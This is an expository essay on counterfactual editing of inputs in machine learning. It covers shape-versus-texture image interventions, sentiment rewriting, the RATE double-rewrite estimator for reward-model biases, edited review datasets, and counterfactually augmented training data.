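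Cutting a cat's silhouette out of a photograph of elephant skin keeps the outline exactly and replaces the whole surface, so it changes only texture if shape means the silhouette. It also removes the eyes, the mouth and the line between the front legs, which Geirhos and colleagues count as shape. Style transfer keeps some of those lines, but it redraws them as wrinkles and adds more wrinkles around the cat. Neither edit changes the cat's texture while keeping all of its contours.

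## Can sentiment be changed without changing topic?

A film reviewer wrote that a film was without a doubt the worst movie, and that they had given it a 2 instead of a 1 because they were a kind person. Reber and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o make the review positive and change nothing else. In the new version, the film is without a doubt the best, but the reviewer still gives it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o kept the topic and the score, but the resulting review makes no sense. Raising the score to a 9 would have made the review coherent, but it would also have changed a fact.

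Sentiment can easily be changed without changing the broad topic, since a hostile review and a friendly one can be about the same film. It is harder to change sentiment without also changing the content, meaning what the reviewer says about the film.

### Words that carry a fact and an opinion

*Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of sentiment analysis, uses the example "The chicken was delicious". To make it negative, an editor needs a word like "unpalatable". "Rude" is just as negative but doesn't apply to chicken, so the editor has to know the topic to change the sentiment. "Delicious" also describes how the chicken tasted, and "unpalatable" reverses that description along with the opinion.

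Changing the sentiment of a longer review is more likely to change something else too. One reviewer in Reber and colleagues' data complained about people who praise a film's acting. When GPT-4o made the review positive, the reviewer complained instead about people who call the acting terrible. The edit changed other viewers' opinions as well as the reviewer's, because a fan of the film has no reason to object to praise.

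Other features, such as length, are easier to change on their own than sentiment. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, includes an instruction for shortening Yelp reviews with the requirement to "Keep every fact, number, name and claim." A careful editor can often meet that requirement when shortening a text, but no one can when changing its sentiment, because a statement like "this is the worst film" is itself a claim.

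### Style transfer and the search for neutral content

Researchers encountered this problem in *text style transfer*, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, where many treated sentiment as a style. Mou and Vechtomova (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, trained a network to encode each sentence as a list of numbers, with one part for sentiment and another for content. To change the sentiment, they kept the content part, replaced the sentiment part with a typical one for the opposite sentiment, and had the network turn the numbers back into words. They reported that the two parts were well separated.

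How impressive this is depends on what the content part contains. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, describes a system of this kind that defines content by a sentence's style-neutral words, ignoring their order. In a kettle review, "leaks" would probably count as content under that definition, since it isn't an obvious sentiment word. A network that keeps the word while switching the sentiment to positive will produce a positive review of a kettle that leaks.

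Other researchers doubted that the separation was possible at all. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of the field, called it an open question. The 2021 survey reports the reply that style and content might be separable in a network's internal numbers even if they are hard to separate word by word. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with edited inputs, because the network still has to output a sentence with some word for how the chicken tasted.

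Researchers mostly moved on without settling the question. The 2020 review describes newer methods that rewrite whole sentences without trying to isolate the content. These methods still face a trade-off between style and content. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) reports wide agreement that stronger changes of style preserve less content. *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising* (2023) adds that the usual word-overlap scores can't measure this loss, because changing the sentiment requires changing some words.

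A prompt in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) describes the task more carefully, as changing the sentiment while leaving "sentiment-independent content" as it was. This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to decide which content is independent of sentiment, and the film reviewer's score of 2 presumably isn't.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that a language model will make off-target changes when it rewrites text. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), is designed to make those changes cancel out.

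1. Label each response $y$ with $W=1$ if it has the target feature and $W=0$ if it doesn't.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to the opposite value.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.

The original's own score is never used. If $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is the result of rewriting $y$ to the value $w$, and $R$ is the reward, the difference for one response is

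$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0. \end{cases}$$

Averaging $\delta$ over all responses estimates the average effect of the feature. Averaging only over responses with $W=1$, or only over those with $W=0$, estimates the effect for that group, and the effects for the two groups can differ.

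To show why one rewrite isn't enough, Reber and colleagues chose a target feature that a reward model should ignore: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
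| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

If we compare the original with its rewrite, the opening vowel seems to have an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. But GPT-4o also made unrequested spelling corrections. Neither of the two rewrites has typing errors, and comparing them gives an effect of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Even a change of fact can cancel in this way. Another review began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" when it reversed the change. The couple has broken up in both rewrites. The rewrites received rewards of −5.2 and −5.1, so the estimated effect of the vowel is only −0.1.

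### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response's attributes into the target feature $W$, the attributes $Z$ that rewriting never affects (such as topic), and the attributes $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling). They write the response as $Y(W,Z,\xi)$ and make two assumptions.

One is about the rewriter. The disturbed attributes must come out with the same distribution, $P_{\text{Re}}$, whichever way the rewrite goes:

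$$\text{Re}(Y(W,Z,\xi),\,1-W) \overset{d}{=} Y(1-W,Z,\tilde\xi), \qquad \tilde\xi \sim P_{\text{Re}}.$$

A model that corrects all typing errors satisfies this condition, and so does one that leaves a random tenth of the words misspelled, as long as it does so equally often in both directions.

The other assumption is about the reward model, which must add up the contribution of the disturbed attributes and the contribution of everything else:

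$$R(Y(W,Z,\xi)) = R_{W,Z}(W,Z) + R_\xi(\xi).$$

(Both terms may also depend on the prompt, which is omitted here.) The theorem also requires that rewards are bounded, the responses are independent draws from one population, and both values of $W$ occur in that population. RATE's estimates are then correct on average, and their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it.

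The main step of the proof is short. For a response with $W=1$, let $\tilde\xi$ be the disturbed attributes after one rewrite and $\tilde{\tilde\xi}$ those after two. The expected difference is

$$R_{W,Z}(1,Z) + E[R_\xi(\tilde{\tilde\xi})] - R_{W,Z}(0,Z) - E[R_\xi(\tilde\xi)].$$

The two expectations are equal because both sets of attributes come from $P_{\text{Re}}$, so only the effect of $W$ is left.

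Additivity matters because RATE measures the effect in cleaned-up text. Suppose positive sentiment adds 3 points to a well-spelled response but only 1 point to a badly spelled one. In a collection where every response is badly spelled, the true effect is 1, but RATE scores only corrected versions, so its estimate is 3. Reber and colleagues offer the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer under some conditions, but they don't claim that the assumptions hold in general.

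### Typing errors, length and real reward models

Reber and colleagues added typing errors to reviews that start with a vowel. As they put errors in more of the words, a plain comparison of average rewards and the comparison using one rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

To test length, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since the length of a review shouldn't affect whether the classifier calls it positive. They built a series of data sets with about 9,000 reviews each, ranging from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The estimate from the plain comparison closely followed this association. The estimate from one rewrite was near zero and drifted downwards as the association grew, while RATE's estimate hardly changed.

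These are good demonstrations, but both are easy cases for the method. GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it is rewriting, as the assumption about the rewriter requires. And most of what GPT-4o adds when it makes a review longer probably doesn't affect a sentiment classifier's score, but it would affect the score from a reward model that favors extra detail.

For real reward models, plain comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including the preference for length. By RATE's estimate, it improved less than it had seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity. However, nobody knows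 the true effects for these models, and off-target changes may depend on the direction of the rewrite, because lengthening an answer adds material while shortening it removes some.

### Negative rewrites that are more specific

RATE can't remove an off-target change if rewriting in one direction makes it and rewriting in the other direction undoes it. Rewriting sentiment seems likely to produce such changes, because people who complain usually name a fault, whereas praise can be vague.

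Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment and gives 5 points to a general review, such as "A lovely kettle", and 6 to a specific one, such as "The lid leaks and the handle gets hot". Suppose also that the rewriter always makes reviews specific when it makes them negative, and general when it makes them positive. With positive sentiment as $W=1$, the results are as follows.

| Original review | Reward | After one rewrite | After two | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
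|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive, general | 5 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| positive, specific | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| negative, general | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| negative, specific | 6 | 5 | 6 | −1 | −1 |

RATE reports that positive sentiment lowers the score by one point, although the true effect is zero. More reviews wouldn't correct this, because every review gives the same wrong answer. If the four kinds of review are equally common, using one rewrite gives −0.5, which halves the error. Comparing the originals directly gives the correct answer of zero, because positive and negative originals both average 5.5.

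The proof shows where the error comes from. If the disturbed attributes follow a distribution $P_1$ after a rewrite to $W=1$, and $P_0$ after a rewrite to $W=0$, the two expectations no longer cancel. The estimate is then off by

$$E_{\xi \sim P_1}[R_\xi(\xi)] - E_{\xi \sim P_0}[R_\xi(\xi)],$$

which is 0 − 1 = −1 for the kettles. The change to "ex-girlfriend" did no harm because GPT-4o left it in place on the way back.

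Some of the rewrites that Reber and colleagues print reverse a fact and then restore it. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice is *able* to do for a student. In the negative version the degree is *unable* to do these things, and in the version rewritten back to positive it prepares the student again. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the negative version and 0.109 for the restored one. RATE attributes the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment, but a reward model could reasonably give a low score to a list of things a degree can't do, whatever its tone. In another case, a list of popular vegetables became a list of unpopular ones.

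Some texts have no sentiment to reverse. Two rewrites turned a neutral question about whether someone wants to fold clothes so they're "perfectly square" into one about folding them so they're "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues check for such cases by reading samples, and say they use only data sets in which the target feature is consistently well defined.

### Where the score of 2 belongs

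RATE is convenient because it doesn't require listing the attributes in $Z$ and $\xi$, but whether its assumptions hold depends on how we divide the attributes. The film reviewer's score of 2, for example, could go in any of the three groups.

If the score is part of the content that rewriting leaves unchanged, GPT-4o's edit was fully correct, even though the review now sounds odd. If "negative" includes giving a low score, the edit was incomplete. If the score is an attribute that rewriting may alter, a rewriter that raises scores in positive versions and lowers them in negative ones violates the assumption about direction.

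Whether RATE's estimate for the kettles was wrong depends on the same choice. If we count naming faults as part of being negative, specificity belongs in the target feature and −1 is the correct effect. RATE provides no way to make this decision, and Reber and colleagues leave it to the wording of the rewriting instruction.

### Restaurant reviews that people edited

Before language models could rewrite text well, researchers paid people to do it. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) expanded 2,299 restaurant reviews to 15,089 texts by having people change the opinion of one aspect at a time (food, service, ambience or noise), rather than the sentiment of the whole review. In their example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people then labelled every text for each aspect, and five rated it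 overall from one to five stars.

In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. Changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, while the same change for noise level raised it by 0.72.

It is less clear what else the edits changed. Two texts form an *edit pair* if they come from the same original and their labels differ for only one aspect. The labels cover only four aspects, so they can't reveal an off-target change to anything else. One reviewer wrote, "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." An editor who had to add a complaint about noise replaced "a HOTEL restaurant" with "an extremely loud restaurant", and the rating fell from 3 to 1. The pair counts as a change of noise alone, even though the edit also removed the remark about the hotel.

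A stranger pair is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most labellers read the first as a complaint about ambience but found no opinion about ambience in the second, so the pair counts as removing a negative opinion of the ambience. The rating rose from 1 to 5 stars, whereas removing such an opinion raised it by 0.91 stars on average.

Abraham and colleagues also had 176 cases in which the same review and the same goal led to two different edits. In most cases, the two edits differed by at most one star. Differences this small should matter little for averages over many reviews, unless the editors' off-target changes tend to go the same way. But a one-star difference matters for a single pair, because it is larger than the average effect of noise.

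Later work has added stricter conditions. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) requires an edit to flip the opinion of one aspect and leave the others unchanged. The new text must also be fluent, close to the original and free of contradictions. These conditions exclude "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which criticises and praises the same part. They also exclude replacing "easy to use" with "a bad laptop", which criticises the whole laptop instead of one aspect.

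An edit that meets these standards can still change a fact. Rafiuddin and colleagues recommend changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly", but they also tell the rewriting model to keep factual details as they are, and it can't strictly do both. Editing only the sentiment about the battery preserves what the reviewer wrote about the screen, but it changes the reviewer's claim about how long the battery lasts.

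### Texts that models write

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that CEBaB's editors changed finished texts and not the process that produced them. They built a successor in which they control that process. For each text, equations set the values of at least eight concepts, such as an applicant's gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, following a fixed outline and set of details about the writer. To change one concept, Toker and colleagues rerun the equations so that any concepts it affects change too, then have GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same outline and details.

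They used these pairs to judge several ways of estimating a concept's effect on a classifier. One method instructed a language model to edit the text and let the consequences of the change follow. Another, *matching*, looked for an existing text that had the new value of the concept and was otherwise similar. Language-model edits had done better than matching on CEBaB but did worse here, with an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best form of matching. Estimates from the edits also agreed with the reference about which of two changes had the larger effect only 49% of the time, compared with 74% for matching.

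Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, and that this helps only when human edits are the standard. This is plausible, but their own standard has a similar weakness. If GPT-4o writes in a warmer tone whenever an applicant has more experience, that warmth counts as part of the "true" effect of experience. They call their texts "silver" rather than gold because the whole process is synthetic.

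Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured off-target changes directly. They scored texts for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and asked language models to change three of the four by stated amounts. Treating the scores as coordinates, they calculated how much of each text's movement was at right angles to the requested direction:

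$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to the request}}{\text{total movement}}.$$

The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median of 0.718. This is the sine of about 46 degrees, so a typical rewrite moved slightly further perpendicular to the requested direction than along it. The 0.718 includes both changes to the feature that should have stayed fixed and changes to the three requested features in the wrong proportions. Prompts that told a model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

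These changes went in a consistent direction, which is the more worrying result for RATE. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text also became more formal. Rewriting it back cancels this only if the easier version stays equally formal. After training on the task, a smaller model was about as accurate when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions as when they moved together, but it still made off-target changes.

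A more recent model also had trouble keeping claims unchanged. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always". The language model Gemma 4 then reworded everything except the sentence containing that claim, with instructions to keep all other facts and qualifications. A review of 24 reworded passages found a possible further change of meaning in 20. Four language models then judged whether the passages kept their original meaning. They wrongly approved the planted change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when Gemma had also reworded the text around it. A short checklist sharply reduced these approvals.

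Rewording a text can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without that comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Gender could still have an effect of its own despite the similar rates, because swapping it might shift answers consistently in one direction while paraphrasing shifts them in both. Yang and colleagues therefore also test for direction, and they found a consistent gender bias in a task that involved guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

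## Are inputs that would never occur naturally still informative?

Suppose an editing program gives a cat in a photograph the skin of an elephant without moving any contours. This changes the texture but not the shape, and the result is an animal that doesn't occur in nature and is unlike anything in the classifier's training photographs. Separating two features that always occur together always produces inputs of this kind, and researchers disagree about how informative a classifier's outputs on them are.

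### Why a strange input may be harmless

Interventions often create combinations that never arise naturally, and much of the point of intervening is to separate things that normally go together. For example, setting the gas grill's flame to 1 while the gas stayed at 3 produced a state that nobody would see by watching the grill, but the model still correctly predicted rare meat.

The prediction about the grill relies on its equations holding in a state that nobody has observed. We need no such assumption for a classifier, because it is a fixed function that returns an output for every array of pixels. We can run it on the strange image and see what it returns. Janzing and colleagues therefore draw a dropped feature's replacement values from its overall distribution, even if some of those values never occur with the values of the other features.

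A ban on unnatural inputs would also leave important questions unanswered. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) allows only interventions whose results have a positive probability in the observed data. For the two-bit images, that leaves (0,0) and (1,1), on which the shape rule and the texture rule agree, so these images can't show which rule a classifier uses. Besides, "unnatural" is a matter of degree. Every new photograph differs from all the training images, and a good classifier should still recognise a purple cow on the moon, an example from *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021).

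### Why it may mislead

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data as "extrapolation, not interpretation". One concern is that the output may reflect the strangeness of the image. If accuracy falls by 30 points when we smooth away the texture of photographs, some of the fall may come from the missing texture, and some may occur because the network was never trained on images of animals that look like plastic.

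*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a test called ROAR, which removes the same content from the training images and retrains the network, so that smooth animals are no longer unfamiliar. This separates the effect of the missing content from the effect of unfamiliar images. But retraining produces a different network. If it learns to recognise smooth cats by their ears, we know that ears are enough to recognise a cat, but not that the original network used them.

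Researchers can also avoid the strangest inputs. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the examples, which *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) criticises because it forces the model to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts the shuffling to reduce extrapolation, and reports that this identifies the important variables much better. But restricted shuffling can't help when two features always go together. If cats always have fur, fur is the only texture that plausibly goes with a cat's outline, so the shuffle changes nothing.

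When an input would never occur naturally, a consistent shift towards one label is better evidence about a feature than a fall in accuracy. With all labels allowed, CNNs on average named neither the shape nor the texture in about three quarters of cue-conflict images, and many of those answers may be reactions to an unfamiliar picture. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why a network would label a cat in elephant skin an elephant rather than any other ImageNet class.

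Even a consistent answer may not explain how the classifier handles ordinary cats. For example, a program could first check whether shape and texture match, then use the shape if they do and the texture if they don't.

| Shape, texture | Do they match? | Feature it reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | shape | 0 |
| (1,1) | yes | shape | 1 |
| (1,0) | no | texture | 0 |
| (0,1) | no | texture | 1 |

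These outputs are identical to the texture rule's, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell the two programs apart, even though the imaginary program reads the shape of every natural image. Giving the cat elephant skin would change the label, which is what an intervention on texture is supposed to find out. But edits to inputs can't show whether the program recognises ordinary cats by their fur, because that depends on the steps inside the program.

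Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, kept the part of a model that turns an input into numbers and replaced only the final part that assigns the label. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed, but the models responded quite differently when the researchers looked for small, meaningful edits that would change a prediction. Edited inputs can therefore reveal differences that ordinary tests miss, though some of those differences may never matter for ordinary inputs.

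### Independent mechanisms

Recombining features makes more sense if separate processes produce them. The *independent mechanisms* assumption is that a causal process consists of autonomous modules, so changing one leaves the others working as before. The features need not be statistically independent. A cat's outline and fur occur together because both come from its being a cat. But if one module produces outlines and another produces surfaces, we can set the first to produce a cat's outline and the second to produce an elephant's skin.

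Sauer and Geiger built an image generator on this assumption. It has three modules, each of which receives a class label $y$ and some random noise $u$:

$$M = f_{\text{shape}}(y_1,u_1), \quad F = f_{\text{texture}}(y_2,u_2), \quad B = f_{\text{background}}(y_3,u_3).$$

$M$ is a mask that is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. A fixed formula then combines the outputs pixel by pixel:

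$$X = M \odot F + (1-M) \odot B.$$

Pixels inside the mask come from the texture image, and the rest come from the background image. During training, all three modules receive the same label. Afterwards, each can receive its own label, which gives $1{,}000^3$ combinations of ImageNet classes.

The modules need help to separate shape from texture, so Sauer and Geiger started from BigGAN, an existing image generator, and gave each module its own objective. An object-finding program helps the shape module produce masks. The texture module has to make images that resemble a grid of 36 small patches cut from inside the object, and the background module has to make images in which the same program detects as little as possible. Without the texture objective or the background objective, the masks collapsed and the modules no longer separated their features.

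The ability to recombine features thus came from structure the researchers imposed, and the same is true in other fields. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) considers models that learn physics from data and then predict what happens at untried values of a parameter. If the researchers specify how the parameter enters the equations, and the learned parts are accurate for the states involved, the prediction is exact. If they don't specify this, no amount of data from the observed range can determine what happens at the untried values.

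The assumption that independent mechanisms produce shape and texture is only approximately true of real animals. An elephant's skin wrinkles where its legs bend, so its texture depends partly on its shape. A module that makes texture from small patches leaves this out. The assumption also describes only how images are generated, so even if it were exactly true, a classifier could still process shape and texture together.

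### Training on recombined images

Sauer and Geiger used the recombined images to train classifiers. In one set of experiments, a handwritten digit's colour or texture predicted its label in the training data but was random in the test data. The table gives the percentage of test digits that a classifier identified correctly. Guessing would give 10%.

| Training images | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
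|---|---|---|---|
| original | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| original and ordinary generated images | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| original and recombined images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

Ordinary generated images hardly helped, so the benefit came from the new combinations and not from having more data.

The results on ImageNet were more modest. Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 with three outputs, one each for shape, texture and background. On the cue-conflict images, the shape output had a shape bias of 55% and the texture output 17%, compared with 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

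The new network also seemed to depend less on backgrounds. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, replacing backgrounds typical of an object's class with random ones lowered its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for an ordinary network. The drop was smaller mostly because the new network was less accurate on typical backgrounds (83.4%, compared with 86.2% for the ordinary network). On random backgrounds, it was only slightly more accurate (80.1%, compared with 78.9%).

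### Who labels the elephant-skinned cat?

We can test a classifier on a strange image without deciding the right answer, but training on the image requires a label. Sauer and Geiger labelled the recombined digits by shape, which also determined the correct answer in the test. If they had labelled the same images by colour, the classifier would have learned to ignore shape.

In the two-bit example, we added the image (1,0), the elephant's outline filled with cat fur, with the label 1, which eliminated the texture rule and the "both" rule. Labeling the same image 0 would have eliminated the shape rule and the "either" rule instead. Let $c(s,t)$ be the concept we want the classifier to learn. We know from natural data that $c(0,0)=0$ and $c(1,1)=1$. The new training example consists of the image (1,0) and the label $c(1,0)$, so someone has to decide $c(1,0)$ before we can add it. We therefore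 can't discover the intended concept by editing images. Asking a hundred people to label the image may be a sensible way to decide, but then the information comes from them.

In an appendix, Sauer and Geiger tried to avoid choosing shape in advance. They trained three classifiers on recombined images, one with labels for the digit's shape, one for its colour and one for the background colour. They then tested each classifier on several collections of digits in which the colours agreed with the correct label to different degrees.

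| Agreement between colours and label | Shape classifier | Digit-colour classifier | Background-colour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.1% | 58.7% | 82.5% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 85.1% | 65.1% | 90.2% |

Only the shape classifier's accuracy stays the same across collections, so they conclude that shape is the causal feature. In the last collection alone, background colour would have looked best. The recombined images made it possible to train the three classifiers, but the comparison between collections identified shape. This comparison assumes that the intended feature is the one with a stable relation to the label. If every collection of horse photographs carried the same photographer's watermark, the watermark would pass this test too.

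### Reviews that people edited to fit a label

With text, researchers often choose the new label first and then have someone write an input to fit it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to revise 2,500 film reviews to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The editors used their own understanding of sentiment to decide what had to change. For example, they sometimes changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", treating the score as part of the sentiment. GPT-4o, in contrast, had left the film reviewer's 2 unchanged.

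Training on originals together with their revisions is called *counterfactual data augmentation*. The table shows the accuracy of a Bi-LSTM (an older type of network) and BERT (an early language model) on original and revised test reviews.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
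| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of data. BERT lost 1.7 points on original reviews and gained 9 on revised ones. It also improved on reviews from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

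The method works by making unedited words uninformative. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative opinion and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so each now appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review. But BERT could tell revised reviews from originals with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the revisions also introduced detectable patterns.

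### Good evidence that nobody edited

Editors can make useful words uninformative in the same way. Suppose an editor makes the review "A thrilling film. I watched it twice." negative by changing only "thrilling" to "dull". The second sentence now appears once with each label, just as "horror" did. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to ignore that sentence, even though people who watch a film twice usually like it.

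Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work this out for a linear classifier. Call a feature *robust* if its relation to the label stays the same in new data, and *spurious* if the relation may change. If editors change all the robust features and nothing else, the classifier learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, the rest look spurious. Let $\mu_r$ be the average of the robust features for one label, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu_{r1}$ be the part that belongs to the edited ones. When the spurious features are equally strong and every feature has a variance of 1, training on the edits gives a larger error than training without them if

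$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

So editors can change features that carry three quarters of the robust signal, by this measure, and still make the classifier worse.

Joshi and He found the same problem in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a model on edits that only inserted words. It scored 79% on new examples of that kind, but only 68% on examples in which editors had replaced words. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 75% on the replacements. Including more kinds of edit improved performance on a different data set. But on that data set, edited data worked better than ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and edited data lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, from 73.8%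 to 70.0%.

Edits can also strengthen a misleading pattern. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", so the edited data linked negation with contradiction even more closely than the originals did. On test sentences that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found no advantage in adding edited examples over adding a similar number of ordinary ones.

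One response was to make larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to edit reviews this way, and in some settings the results were better training data than people's minimal edits. This fits Joshi and He's diagnosis, since a larger edit changes more of the useful evidence. However, larger edits also make it harder to tell which feature was changed.

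### Results from 2026

Recent results are mixed and seem to depend heavily on the quality of the edits. Rafiuddin and colleagues trained models to judge opinions about single aspects of a product. Adding edits that had passed their checks raised accuracy on ordinary tests from 87.2% to 88.4%, and accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Swapping words from a list lowered accuracy on ordinary tests to 86.8% and raised accuracy on edited pairs only to 64.1%. The large gain is on edited texts, as one would expect from training on edited texts. In *Macro* (2026), edits that a language model wrote without further training lowered accuracy on both data sets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only the edits from the paper's own method helped on both.

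Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, also found mixed effects across six languages and concluded that flaws in the edits limited the gains. They used language models to edit each text so that a trained classifier would change its prediction. This worked about nine times in ten for the topic of English sentences, but only about half the time or less for inference. When the prediction doesn't change, either the edit is inadequate or the classifier is wrong, and a researcher who adds the text to the training data has to decide which.

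Many researchers now leave this decision to a model. *Macro* keeps an edited text for training only if a model gives it the intended label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) has a second language model compare the original answer with the edited one in both orders, and discards the pair unless both verdicts match the intended label. These checks catch careless edits, but they don't solve the labelling problem. If the checking model labels misspelled praise as hostile, it will approve the examples that teach the next model the same mistake.

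### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

Instead of writing new texts, researchers can train on natural ones and penalise a classifier for depending on the wrong feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor $f$ *counterfactually invariant* to a feature $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

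where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$. Natural data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this directly. But invariance has consequences that we can check, and they depend on how the label arose.

Suppose the label is a film's star rating and $Z$ is its genre. The reviewer's rating influences what they write, so the label causes the text. Suppose that 40 of 50 romantic comedies have high ratings, but only 10 of 50 horror films do. A perfect predictor that ignores genre will predict a high rating for 80% of the comedies and 20% of the horror films. Its predictions are therefore associated with genre, though changing a film's genre would not change them. Among films with the same rating, the association disappears:

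$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y.$$

Requiring equally many high predictions for both genres would force this predictor to make mistakes.

Now suppose the label is whether shoppers vote a review helpful, and $Z$ is its sentiment. Here the text causes the label. Book reviews may be more positive, and people who buy books may also vote more generously, so sentiment and votes have a common cause. Veitch and colleagues assume that whatever sentiment doesn't affect, such as the amount of detail in this example, is equally common in positive and negative reviews. An invariant predictor that relies on detail then satisfies

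$$f(X) \perp Z.$$

Here, comparing only reviews with the same label would be a mistake. Among helpful reviews, many of the positive ones got their votes from generous book buyers and may contain less detail, so a good predictor will give them lower scores on average. If the association instead comes from how someone selected the reviews, and sentiment adds nothing useful of its own, the condition for star ratings applies again.

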